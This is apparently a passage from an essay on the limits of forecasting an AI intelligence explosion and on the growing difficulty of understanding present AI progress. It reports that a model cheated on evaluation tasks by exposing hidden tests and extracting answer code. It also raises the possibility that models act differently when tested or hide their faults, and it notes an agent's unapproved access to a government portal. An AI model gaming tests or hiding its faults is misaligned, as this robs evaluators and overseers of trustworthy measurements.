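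Even perfect records would be slow to show whether growth is steady or accelerating towards an explosion. Suppose each doubling of progress takes about three-quarters as long as the last. By the formulas of Li and colleagues, an observer who times every doubling exactly needs at least six of them to distinguish this pattern from steady growth with no more than a 5% chance of error either way. By then, about 80% of the expected time to the explosion has passed.

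Even with every parameter in the same model known, chance makes the timing of the explosion uncertain. If the current doubling time is 4.5 months, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of about 10 to 32 months. Someone who wants a 95% chance of having a safety measure ready in time, when it takes a year to put in place, would have to start while the doubling time was still at least 5.6 months.

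All of this assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and similar curves have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to between one and two thousand years of world population data and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues note that this date is now a month away and the population is still finite. The feedback driving population growth weakened, and the earlier data had not shown that it would.

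*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a reason to expect AI growth to depart from the curve too: each turn of the feedback loop probably takes some minimum time. The effect is easiest to see in an old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double computing speed in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed reaches infinity at the end of year four. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 46 and a half months, and each one after that takes a month. At the end of year four, speed has increased 64-fold instead of becoming infinite.

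A minimum doubling time of one month still allows a 4,096-fold increase in a year. The minimum turns the explosive curve back into an ordinary exponential, though an extremely steep one, and the paper predicts that this too will eventually flatten. Forecasting would therefore be hardest for a limited period, but forecasters wouldn't know beforehand when that period would begin or how high the curve would rise before it flattened.

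### Events that void a plan

Some plans fail because something happens that their makers did not allow for, even though every trend line was right. A school system that signs a long contract for essay-marking software may find that a free product does the job better, that a court forbids automated marking, or that essays stop being a useful way to assess anyone. If events that would void the plan arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, independently of one another, the chance that it survives *T* years is

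e^(−rT)

If a plan has an even chance of lasting ten years, events that would end it occur at a rate of about 0.07 a year. If such events become ten times as frequent, the plan has an even chance of lasting only one year, and its chance of lasting ten years drops from 50% to about 0.1%.

For this argument, *r* counts only the events that void the plan in question, so technology could produce ten times as many surprises without raising *r* for a reservoir. Faster change plausibly raises *r*, because a world with more inventions probably has more that matter to a school system, but nobody has measured this link. Farmer and Lafond found breaks in the trends of their 53 technologies, though not so many or so large that forecasting became useless. That is reassuring about forecasts of costs but less so about plans, because the contract for essay marking could become pointless even if the price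 of software fell exactly as forecast.

The formula also makes two strong assumptions. One is that events are independent, whereas inventions tend to set off other inventions. Suppose disruptive events average one a year but come in bursts of five, so a burst arrives every five years on average. A plan then has an 82% chance of surviving any given year, compared with 37% if the same number of events occurred independently. Clustering improves the plan's chances because one event is enough to end it, so the other four in a burst do no further harm.

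Assuming a constant rate errs in the other direction if change is accelerating. If the rate starts at the same value but doubles every year, the plan's half-life falls from ten years to about three, even though its first year is nearly as safe as before. A planner who estimates *r* from the recent past will therefore be too optimistic, especially about the plan's later years.

It is also hard to decide what to count. Li and colleagues raise this problem about their own model, in which research advances through a series of randomly timed ideas. The modeller chooses what counts as one idea, and if several small steps are grouped into one large idea, the waiting times generally no longer follow the simple law. Disruptive events have the same problem. The arrival of AI that writes software could count as one event or several dozen, and the estimate of *r* depends on that choice. I would therefore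 trust the formula for the direction and rough size of the effect, but not for any particular half-life.

### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until they swamp the forecast. If an initial error δ₀ grows at rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

When a process speeds up, foresight shortens in direct proportion, and better information lengthens it only slowly. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is a hundred times its initial size. That takes between six and seven doublings, or about 13 days. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add less than a week. If the weather changed ten times as fast, the original forecast would be useless after little more than a day.

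Some computer scientists conclude from this that AI would be a far better engineer than chief executive. They argue that forecasting skill helps most at medium range. Over very short periods a simple rule often does well enough, and over very long ones chaos makes a brilliant forecaster no better than someone with a rule of thumb. They think companies and countries are complicated enough to behave in this way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly notes that even an optimal reasoner might find prediction intractable where systems are chaotic or other agents are involved.

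Critics reply that this misapplies chaos theory, whose standard result concerns systems that stay within a limited range of states. Weather, for example, varies within the range set by the climate, and its starting state eventually stops mattering. Technology and wealth, however, have grown for a very long time without settling into a fixed range, and a country that is well ahead today will probably still be affected by its lead in ten years. Information about the present therefore keeps some predictive value. Defenders of the original argument answer that one can split the future into a trend, which a simple rule captures well, and a chaotic remainder, which is just noise over long periods.

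I think the critics are right that chaos is a poor model of technological growth as a whole, but that doesn't make long-range forecasts reliable. In a bounded system, errors eventually stop growing. A temperature forecast for next November, for example, can't be off by more than the range of temperatures possible in November. Technology has no such nearby limit, so an error in estimating its growth rate can keep compounding for as long as the growth lasts. The exchange suggests looking for chaos in the details rather than the overall trend, such as which company leads or which of two similar products wins. These details were also hard to predict when change was slow, and acceleration makes them harder to predict only if it makes errors grow faster, for example because firms react to one another in days instead of months.

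### What stays predictable

Physical limits hold however fast the world changes. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be bound by physics and by the mathematics of computation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's some 200 billion stars, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. This knowledge is secure, but the limits are so far above present technology that most planners can do little with it. Genewein and colleagues concede that it will remain difficult to predict where AI progress levels off.

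Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically wait on years of manufacturing and construction. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that one turn of the feedback loop takes decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. An official who counts the chip factories now under construction therefore learns a good deal about the supply of chips in two years' time, but much less about what those chips will be able to do, which better software could multiply.

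Planners can also use slow physical work to predict where trouble is likely. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time. A health ministry can foresee that making and delivering vaccines will be its bottleneck without knowing which virus is coming or when. But some delays hold up progress less than they seem to. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, but a company doesn't have to wait for the next training run if it can keep improving the model it has.

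Incentives are fairly predictable too. Automating AI research offers a large competitive advantage, so AI companies will probably keep trying to do it, whichever technical approach turns out to work. It is harder to predict what people will do from what they want. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead in military AI has a strong reason to respond, but Chan and colleagues mention both threats and actual pre-emptive action as possible responses, and the difference matters to a defence planner. Laws and treaties can also change the incentives.

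It is usually much safer to predict a trend's direction than its speed. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for one decade. Predicting that both will be higher in three years is much safer than predicting a specific figure. When solar panels cost $0.82 per watt, down from about $1,910 in 1956 after adjusting for inflation, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much or more in 2030 at roughly 5%. However, the predicted direction has to come from the record of the technology in question. Over 150 years the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three with no trend. Nuclear power generally became more expensive, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were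 too low by a factor of about three.

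## Whether uncertainty falls as the event gets closer

So far the forecaster has always looked a fixed number of years ahead. But transformative AI, if it is coming at all, would arrive at a particular time, so it gets a year closer every year. People can usually predict near events better than distant ones. If that holds here, planners should learn more each year about the event they most want to plan for, contrary to the planning argument.

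In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy research group, Toby Ord argued that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might learn afterwards that another risk mattered more, that she had picked the wrong part of the problem, that AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Someone who starts later is less likely to waste effort in these ways, and Ord saw this as a reason to postpone some kinds of work.

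Events since then mostly support him. In 2014 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and nobody had built a large language model of today's kind, so a safety researcher had to guess what sort of system to worry about. A researcher today can run experiments on the leading models and name the few companies most likely to build the next ones. She has far less to guess, though she could still be wrong, for example if the decisive method turns out to be a new one.

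### Pretending that the event is near

Holden Karnofsky proposed getting some of this benefit early through *nearcasting*, which means asking what to do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. The name comes from election "nowcasts", which estimate who would win if people voted today.

Karnofsky's own nearcast is about an invented company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its models by rewarding behaviour that people approve of. It can also hold a system back for six to 24 months without a less careful rival overtaking it. These assumptions let a planner ask concrete questions, such as which safety measures Magma should take in those months. He thought the exercise most useful if transformative AI does come soon, because the world would then be most like today's and people would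 have the least time to think.

A nearcast removes uncertainty only by assumption. It can show what would be sensible if the event were near, but it gives no evidence that it is. People have some trust in nowcasts because elections happen often enough to check them, but nobody can check a nearcast that way. The nearcast's assumptions are also hard to reconcile, because a world that barely changes until a year before transformative AI must then change extremely suddenly. Karnofsky himself expected a more gradual transition, in which a real company in Magma's position would operate in a world that had already changed a good deal.

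### Two kinds of uncertainty

Ord's argument is about uncertainty over who will build transformative AI, by what method and when. The argument for shrinking foresight is about uncertainty over what the world will be like a fixed number of years from now. The same person can become less uncertain about the first while becoming more uncertain about the second.

Suppose transformative AI will arrive in 2036, although nobody knows this. A finance ministry writes one five-year plan in 2026 and another in 2034. The ministry's estimates in this table are invented:

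| | Plan written in 2026 | Plan written in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely dates for transformative AI | 2032 to 2060 | 2035 to 2038 |
| Companies that might build it first | about twelve | two |
| Last year of the plan | 2031 | 2039 |
| Likely change in tax revenue by then | −5% to +20% | −40% to +200% |

Between the first plan and the second, the range of likely dates for transformative AI shrinks from 28 years to three, while the range for tax revenue grows from 25 percentage points to 240. These estimates are consistent because the first revenue forecast is for 2031, before the event, and the second is for 2039, after it. The ministry could know the exact day in 2036 on which transformative AI will arrive and still have little idea what wages people will earn, and pay tax on, three years later.

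This widening would happen even if the decade before 2036 were uneventful, because every five-year plan written after 2031 would still run past 2036. It requires only that the event changes the world a great deal, which is true of transformative AI by definition, and that people can't foresee how. Faster change beforehand would only make the widening start sooner. A ministry that already takes an arrival date of 2029 seriously has the 2034 problem now.

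Knowing more about the event somewhat reduces the second kind of uncertainty. By 2034 officials could test systems much like the final one, work out which occupations those systems threaten, and list the taxes that depend on wages in those occupations. They would also know that a detailed five-year plan was a bad idea, which officials in 2026 could only suspect.

### How detailed forecasts of AI have done

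In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, a story of AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, taking the years he had already written as given. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his story.

It stayed closer than he expected. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

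| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |

The grader was especially impressed by Kokotajlo's figure for the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024. One of the worst predictions was that the chip shortage would ease that year because the industry had built many new factories. Seven had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Overall, the technical predictions seemed more accurate than those about society.

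These grades are rough because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the predictions were as vague as "the hype is building". People also took an interest in this essay partly because it had done well, so a fairer test would grade the other stories from the workshop Kokotajlo wrote it for.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) reviewed Daniel Kokotajlo's essay with him. Kokotajlo had correctly expected that by 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He had also expected AI assistants to become much more useful in 2026, and both he and Collier thought they had. But he had wrongly expected developers to achieve this by training agents on games, when they instead used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

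Kokotajlo was most wrong about politics, where he expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow until, by 2026, ideological groups used entirely separate technology. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he wasn't sure how much hidden influence AI already has. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his later co-authors, also counts the propaganda prediction as a miss and adds two errors of timing. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

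Kokotajlo foresaw the route to transformative AI better than he foresaw changes in the wider world, which fits the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. But he foresaw much of that route five years ahead, by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step was. This suggests uncertainty about the event depends on how many new ideas are still needed as well as how many years remain.

A smaller example supports the same conclusion. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track (the growth of AI ability, computing power and investment), two as open and two as too early to grade. The one clear miss was a prediction about the industry's structure, that openly available models would fade.

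### Distance in years and distance in change

Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, covers fewer years than his 2021 essay, but he told Collier that it looks further ahead in technological change. The 2021 essay went from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason at length, then to agents. *AI 2027* starts with agents and continues through large organizations of them, new ways of learning and an intelligence explosion. If each of these steps makes a forecast less reliable, forecasting two or three years ahead in a faster world can be as hard as forecasting five years ahead used to be.

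The scenario *AI 2027* says its forecast becomes substantially more uncertain after 2026, partly because those years are further off and partly because AI's effects on the world start to compound in 2027. Only the first reason would apply if the world changed at a constant pace.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, concluded that the quantities forecast for 2025 had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, two years of the scenario would take about three years in reality. The project was grading its own predictions, and a commenter suggested that it treated the qualitative ones less rigorously than the benchmark and revenue figures.

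Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule too, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. In 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues' best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, but they called their uncertainty "extremely wide" because companies disclose so little. This is a problem for Ord's argument, because uncertainty about the event need not fall as it gets closer if the companies involved also become more secretive. In 2021 Kokotajlo could forecast the size of the largest training run three years ahead fairly well, but in 2026 he couldn't tell how large the latest one had been.

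### What studies of forecasters show

Studies with many forecasters confirm that predictions about the more distant future are less accurate. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades. He later reported that their accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead.

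How quickly accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead depends on the subject. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines experts' estimates, made in 1988 and 1997, of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these slow-changing topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on topics where expertise had not helped even at short range. AI changes much faster than either subject, so success with 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation is weak evidence that anyone can forecast AI that far ahead.

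*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* offers a cruder comparison. It gives Kokotajlo's predictions an average score of 1.43 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), though its own yearly counts average 1.34. An earlier study gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average, 0.82 on the same scale.

This evidence supports Ord's premise that the same people do better on nearer events, but it doesn't show whether forecasts over a fixed distance are getting worse. Testing that would require comparing one-year forecasts from 2021, 2026 and 2030, all scored by the same rules. The closest available comparison is between the first graded years of Kokotajlo's two scenarios. Seven of nine predictions for 2022 from the earlier scenario were right, while the quantities in *AI 2027* moved at 65% of the expected pace in 2025. The second result looks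 worse, but the later predictions were more precise and were scored differently. For now, the case that uncertainty over a fixed distance is rising depends mainly on reasoning.

### Whether the forecast dates are converging

If people are becoming less uncertain about the event, their forecasts of when it will happen should move closer together. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the spread between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed, but it gives no figure with this claim.

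Central estimates from different years allow a rough check. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model that estimated the computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with the brain and other biological systems. The other estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and an expert panel whose figure appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

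| Forecasts made in | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Gap | Longer wait ÷ shorter wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 (Cotra) | 2070 (Metaculus) | 20 years | 1.7 |
| 2022 | 2040 (Cotra) | 2060 (AI researchers) | 20 years | 2.1 |
| 2026 | 2032 (Metaculus) | 2050 (expert panel) | 18 years | 4.0 |

On this evidence, the dates have moved earlier without coming much closer together. The rows compare different people and different definitions, so the drop from 20 years to 18 means little. The last column is more useful for planning. In 2020, either date left about three decades or more to prepare. Now one leaves six years and the other 24, so a similar gap matters much more.

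Even real convergence would not prove that the forecasts were accurate. Forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this can lead many of them to make the same mistake.

Forecast dates for advanced AI have also tended to recede. Ord's 2014 essay used a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040; among leading researchers it was 2050. Twelve years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave 2050. The newer forecast is for a more demanding kind of AI, so experts may well now expect any given level of ability sooner than they did before. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", in which people tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever someone asks them. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which was 24 years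 away at the time, and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's date of 2050 is also 24 years away now.

The predicted date of transformative AI can keep moving back even if the forecasts are sound. If transformative AI depends on a single breakthrough with a 3% chance of happening in any given year, the date by which it is more likely than not to have happened will always be about 23 years away until it happens. The breakthrough would come without warning, and its timing would not become clearer in the years before. Ord's argument is therefore strongest if AI approaches through steady, measurable progress, such as the growth of METR's task time horizon.

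### How much of the gap is definition

Forecasts from 2026 look even further apart when they predict different milestones. The AI Futures Project's medians ranged from about 2028 to 2030 for an "automated coder", which could take over all the programming work at an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert median for AGI was at least twenty years later.

Much of this gap comes from different definitions. An automated coder has to master one kind of work, while the institute's AGI has to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. The 2050 estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. They therefore gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050, and the date at which they would give even odds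 is later.

Metaculus asks largely the same community about two levels of AI, which gives some idea of how much a definition can matter. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. If the step from an automated coder to AGI as the institute defines it took four to ten years, the AI Futures forecast would imply AGI between 2032 and 2040. That would still leave at least ten years of disagreement that the definitions don't explain.

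However, someone could accept both 2029 for an automated coder and 2050 for AGI. They would have to think that automated programming will do little to speed up the rest of AI research, or that other occupations are much harder to automate than programming. The AI Futures forecasters expect automated coding to speed up AI research considerably, so part of the apparent disagreement about timelines is about takeoff speed.

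Forecasts also vary with wording, even when the meaning hardly changes. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* and 2116 for full automation of every *occupation*. Sarma and colleagues attribute this 69-year gap partly to the time needed to deploy the machines, but respondents were instructed to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close. The gap therefore suggests that many respondents did not have a stable view about either. Sarma and colleagues also report that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Getting closer to transformative AI would not by itself remove this kind of error.

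Some disagreement remains even when people share definitions and evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One of the main disputes is whether larger versions of current systems will be enough to reach AGI or fundamentally new ideas are needed. Larger training runs should provide evidence on this, so this disagreement could well narrow as the event gets closer.

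### Revisions in both directions

Most large revisions to forecasts since 2020 have moved the date earlier. The Metaculus median for AGI went from about 2070 to about 2033 in six years. AI researchers moved their estimate from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Cotra's median went from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years. A commenter in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* argues that her elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, and that its error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. If so, correcting a single estimate can move a forecast by a decade.

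Kokotajlo moved in the other direction in late 2025, changing his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues say the difference matters little in practice, because either date is far earlier than most people expected five years before. That is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to prepare at all. But a team that needs three years to build and test a safety measure would finish in time only if the later date is right.

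His revision also shows why measuring uncertainty in years can be misleading. It moved the expected date by only three years, compared with 37 on Metaculus, but that lengthened the expected wait from about two years to about five. The Metaculus change shortened the wait from about fifty years to about seven. As the expected date gets closer, forecasts must be much more precise in years to be equally useful to someone deciding what there is still time to do.

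## Whether the present becomes harder to understand

A forecast has to start from an estimate of present conditions. Someone who expects the length of the tasks AI can do to double every four months still needs to know how long those tasks are now, and in 2026 even the people who measure this had trouble determining it. The third step of the argument is that, as transformative AI approaches, well-informed people are increasingly wrong or divided about what is already happening.

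### Tests that give several answers

In June METR (2026) tried to measure the task time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model planted code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how one scores these attempts:

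| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because leaving out the cheated attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The other two rules have a different problem, which is that a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown whether it can do the task.

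Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule changes the measured horizon as much as a year and a half of progress would.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend both supported this. The inference was reasonable and answered the most urgent question. But an evaluator who falls back on the trend is most likely to be wrong when a model has jumped above it, which is the case planners most need to know about. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

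ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal, which people can do in every game. This benchmark went wrong for another reason: a model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's newer model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and leaves the model to choose what to write in the notes it carries forward. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

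Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the reasoning effort setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on OpenAI's preferred harness and 35.2% on the standard one.

Both results are sound. The lower one is better for comparing companies, and the higher one is probably closer to what a customer with OpenAI's own software would get. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that news reports, including its own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also better than its score suggested. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official harness.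 With the two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

A near-perfect score also means the benchmark can no longer show how much better the next model is. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even in games it could solve, but with OpenAI's features Astra needed fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still says the result does not show that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

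Despite this, people could still tell the general direction. A school board deciding whether its pupils will have access to capable AI doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 63% or 100%. But the exact figure matters to a company that has promised stronger safeguards once its models reach a stated level, and to a government that has to decide whether the company has kept its promise.

### What outsiders learn, and when

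Developers run new models inside the company before anyone else can use them, so the public's picture would be out of date even if every test worked perfectly. How much this matters depends on the speed of progress. If outsiders are *L* months behind and some measure of ability doubles every *D* months, they underestimate its current level by a factor of

2^(L/D)

When people learn about AI progress three months late, the true level of ability is only 9% higher than they think if ability doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law. If it doubles every four months, the true level is about 1.7 times what they think, and if it doubles every month, it is eight times. Faster change therefore makes the present harder to understand even if companies become no more secretive.

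News of incidents can also take months to come out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. Only better monitoring would have helped OpenAI find out sooner, but a legal deadline for reporting could shorten the delay between a company learning of an incident and telling the government.

Outside evaluators see more than the public, but under conditions the developer sets. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received answers to a questionnaire about risk, the model's raw reasoning, and a version of the model without safeguards. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says their review did not lead it to change any conclusion, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public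 information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

Good behaviour may also become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, since OpenAI would then probably catch worse tendencies too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide them. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether such a model was safer or more dangerous, and testing a finished model before release does not give them that access.

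Some of that access may be coming. In *AI #197*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi reports that OpenAI will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI has also published how its basic models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has changed over time, and suggested that others use it to follow progress. Perplexity avoids the problem of cheating on tasks. But OpenAI does the measuring, and a ministry can't tell from a given improvement in predicting text which jobs the model can now do.

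### Persuasion, and refusing to be persuaded

Even when the facts are public, people have to work out which claims to believe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term *epistemic disruption* for the ways very advanced AI could change how people reason, individually and collectively. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect these changes to be good on balance, but they fear that AI could give anyone the equivalent of a large team of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers to argue for any falsehood. The world already spends perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so the money for this exists.

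MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the opposite danger, that people who know AI can argue well for anything may stop listening to arguments, including good ones. During an intelligence explosion, AI might discover important truths that ought to overturn existing plans, and society might ignore them out of habit, vested interest or distrust. They suggest that ignoring such truths could be a bigger risk than the disruption the truths would cause if people believed them. Teaching officials to distrust persuasive AI, as a defence against propaganda, will also make them slower to accept a correct warning from it.

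The power of AI to persuade now has strong experimental support. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers come mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with that group:

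| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | Further shift AI achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them also had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. Their results improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

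The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, but these are group averages, so they can't show how an extra claim affects any one person.

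The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants seemed largely unable to detect errors, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were linked as closely as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the fundraisers by just under 7p.

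Most of these effects did not last. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations four and a half months later. One conversation does little lasting damage, so much of the harm depends on how often people have them. Campaigns will also struggle to reproduce the experiment's conditions, because few voters will discuss policy with a stranger's chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid. This may help explain why the divisive AI propaganda that Kokotajlo expected by 2026 has not visibly taken over politics.

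The study measured how much people's opinions changed, not how accurate their beliefs were, so it is only indirect evidence that AI makes the present more confusing. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, and talking to one of those could leave a voter better informed. Others were far less accurate. There is little sign yet of the opposite danger, that people become too suspicious, since earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But people may grow more suspicious after being fooled a few times.

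### Whether AI can restore understanding

The same abilities could help people understand what is happening. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. An AI fact-checker could also discuss a question for as long as the reader wants, whereas people lose patience.

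*AI tools for strategic awareness*, from the research organization Forethought, proposes three tools that would help people and organizations understand their situation. The first, "ambient superforecasting", would let anyone type in a question about the future and get probabilities as good as those of a superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predicting events. The second would write scenarios on demand, so that an official could explore what might follow from each course of action. The third, automated open-source intelligence, would analyse public information well enough to expose politicians and companies when they act in their own interest. It comes closest to addressing confusion about the present, although it couldn't find unpublished information.

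Forethought's podcast has also discussed AI inspectors that could verify whether a party is keeping an arms agreement without revealing its secrets. If the same approach worked for AI companies, evaluators might no longer have to choose between access and independence.

A reader with experience of scenario planning objected to the scenario tool, arguing that few people may read the finished scenarios and that much of the benefit comes from getting the relevant people in a room to think about the future. If a machine did this for them, decision-makers could lose the skill, and people with unwritten knowledge would no longer contribute. This is a good reason not to automate the meeting, but an AI could still prepare material for it.

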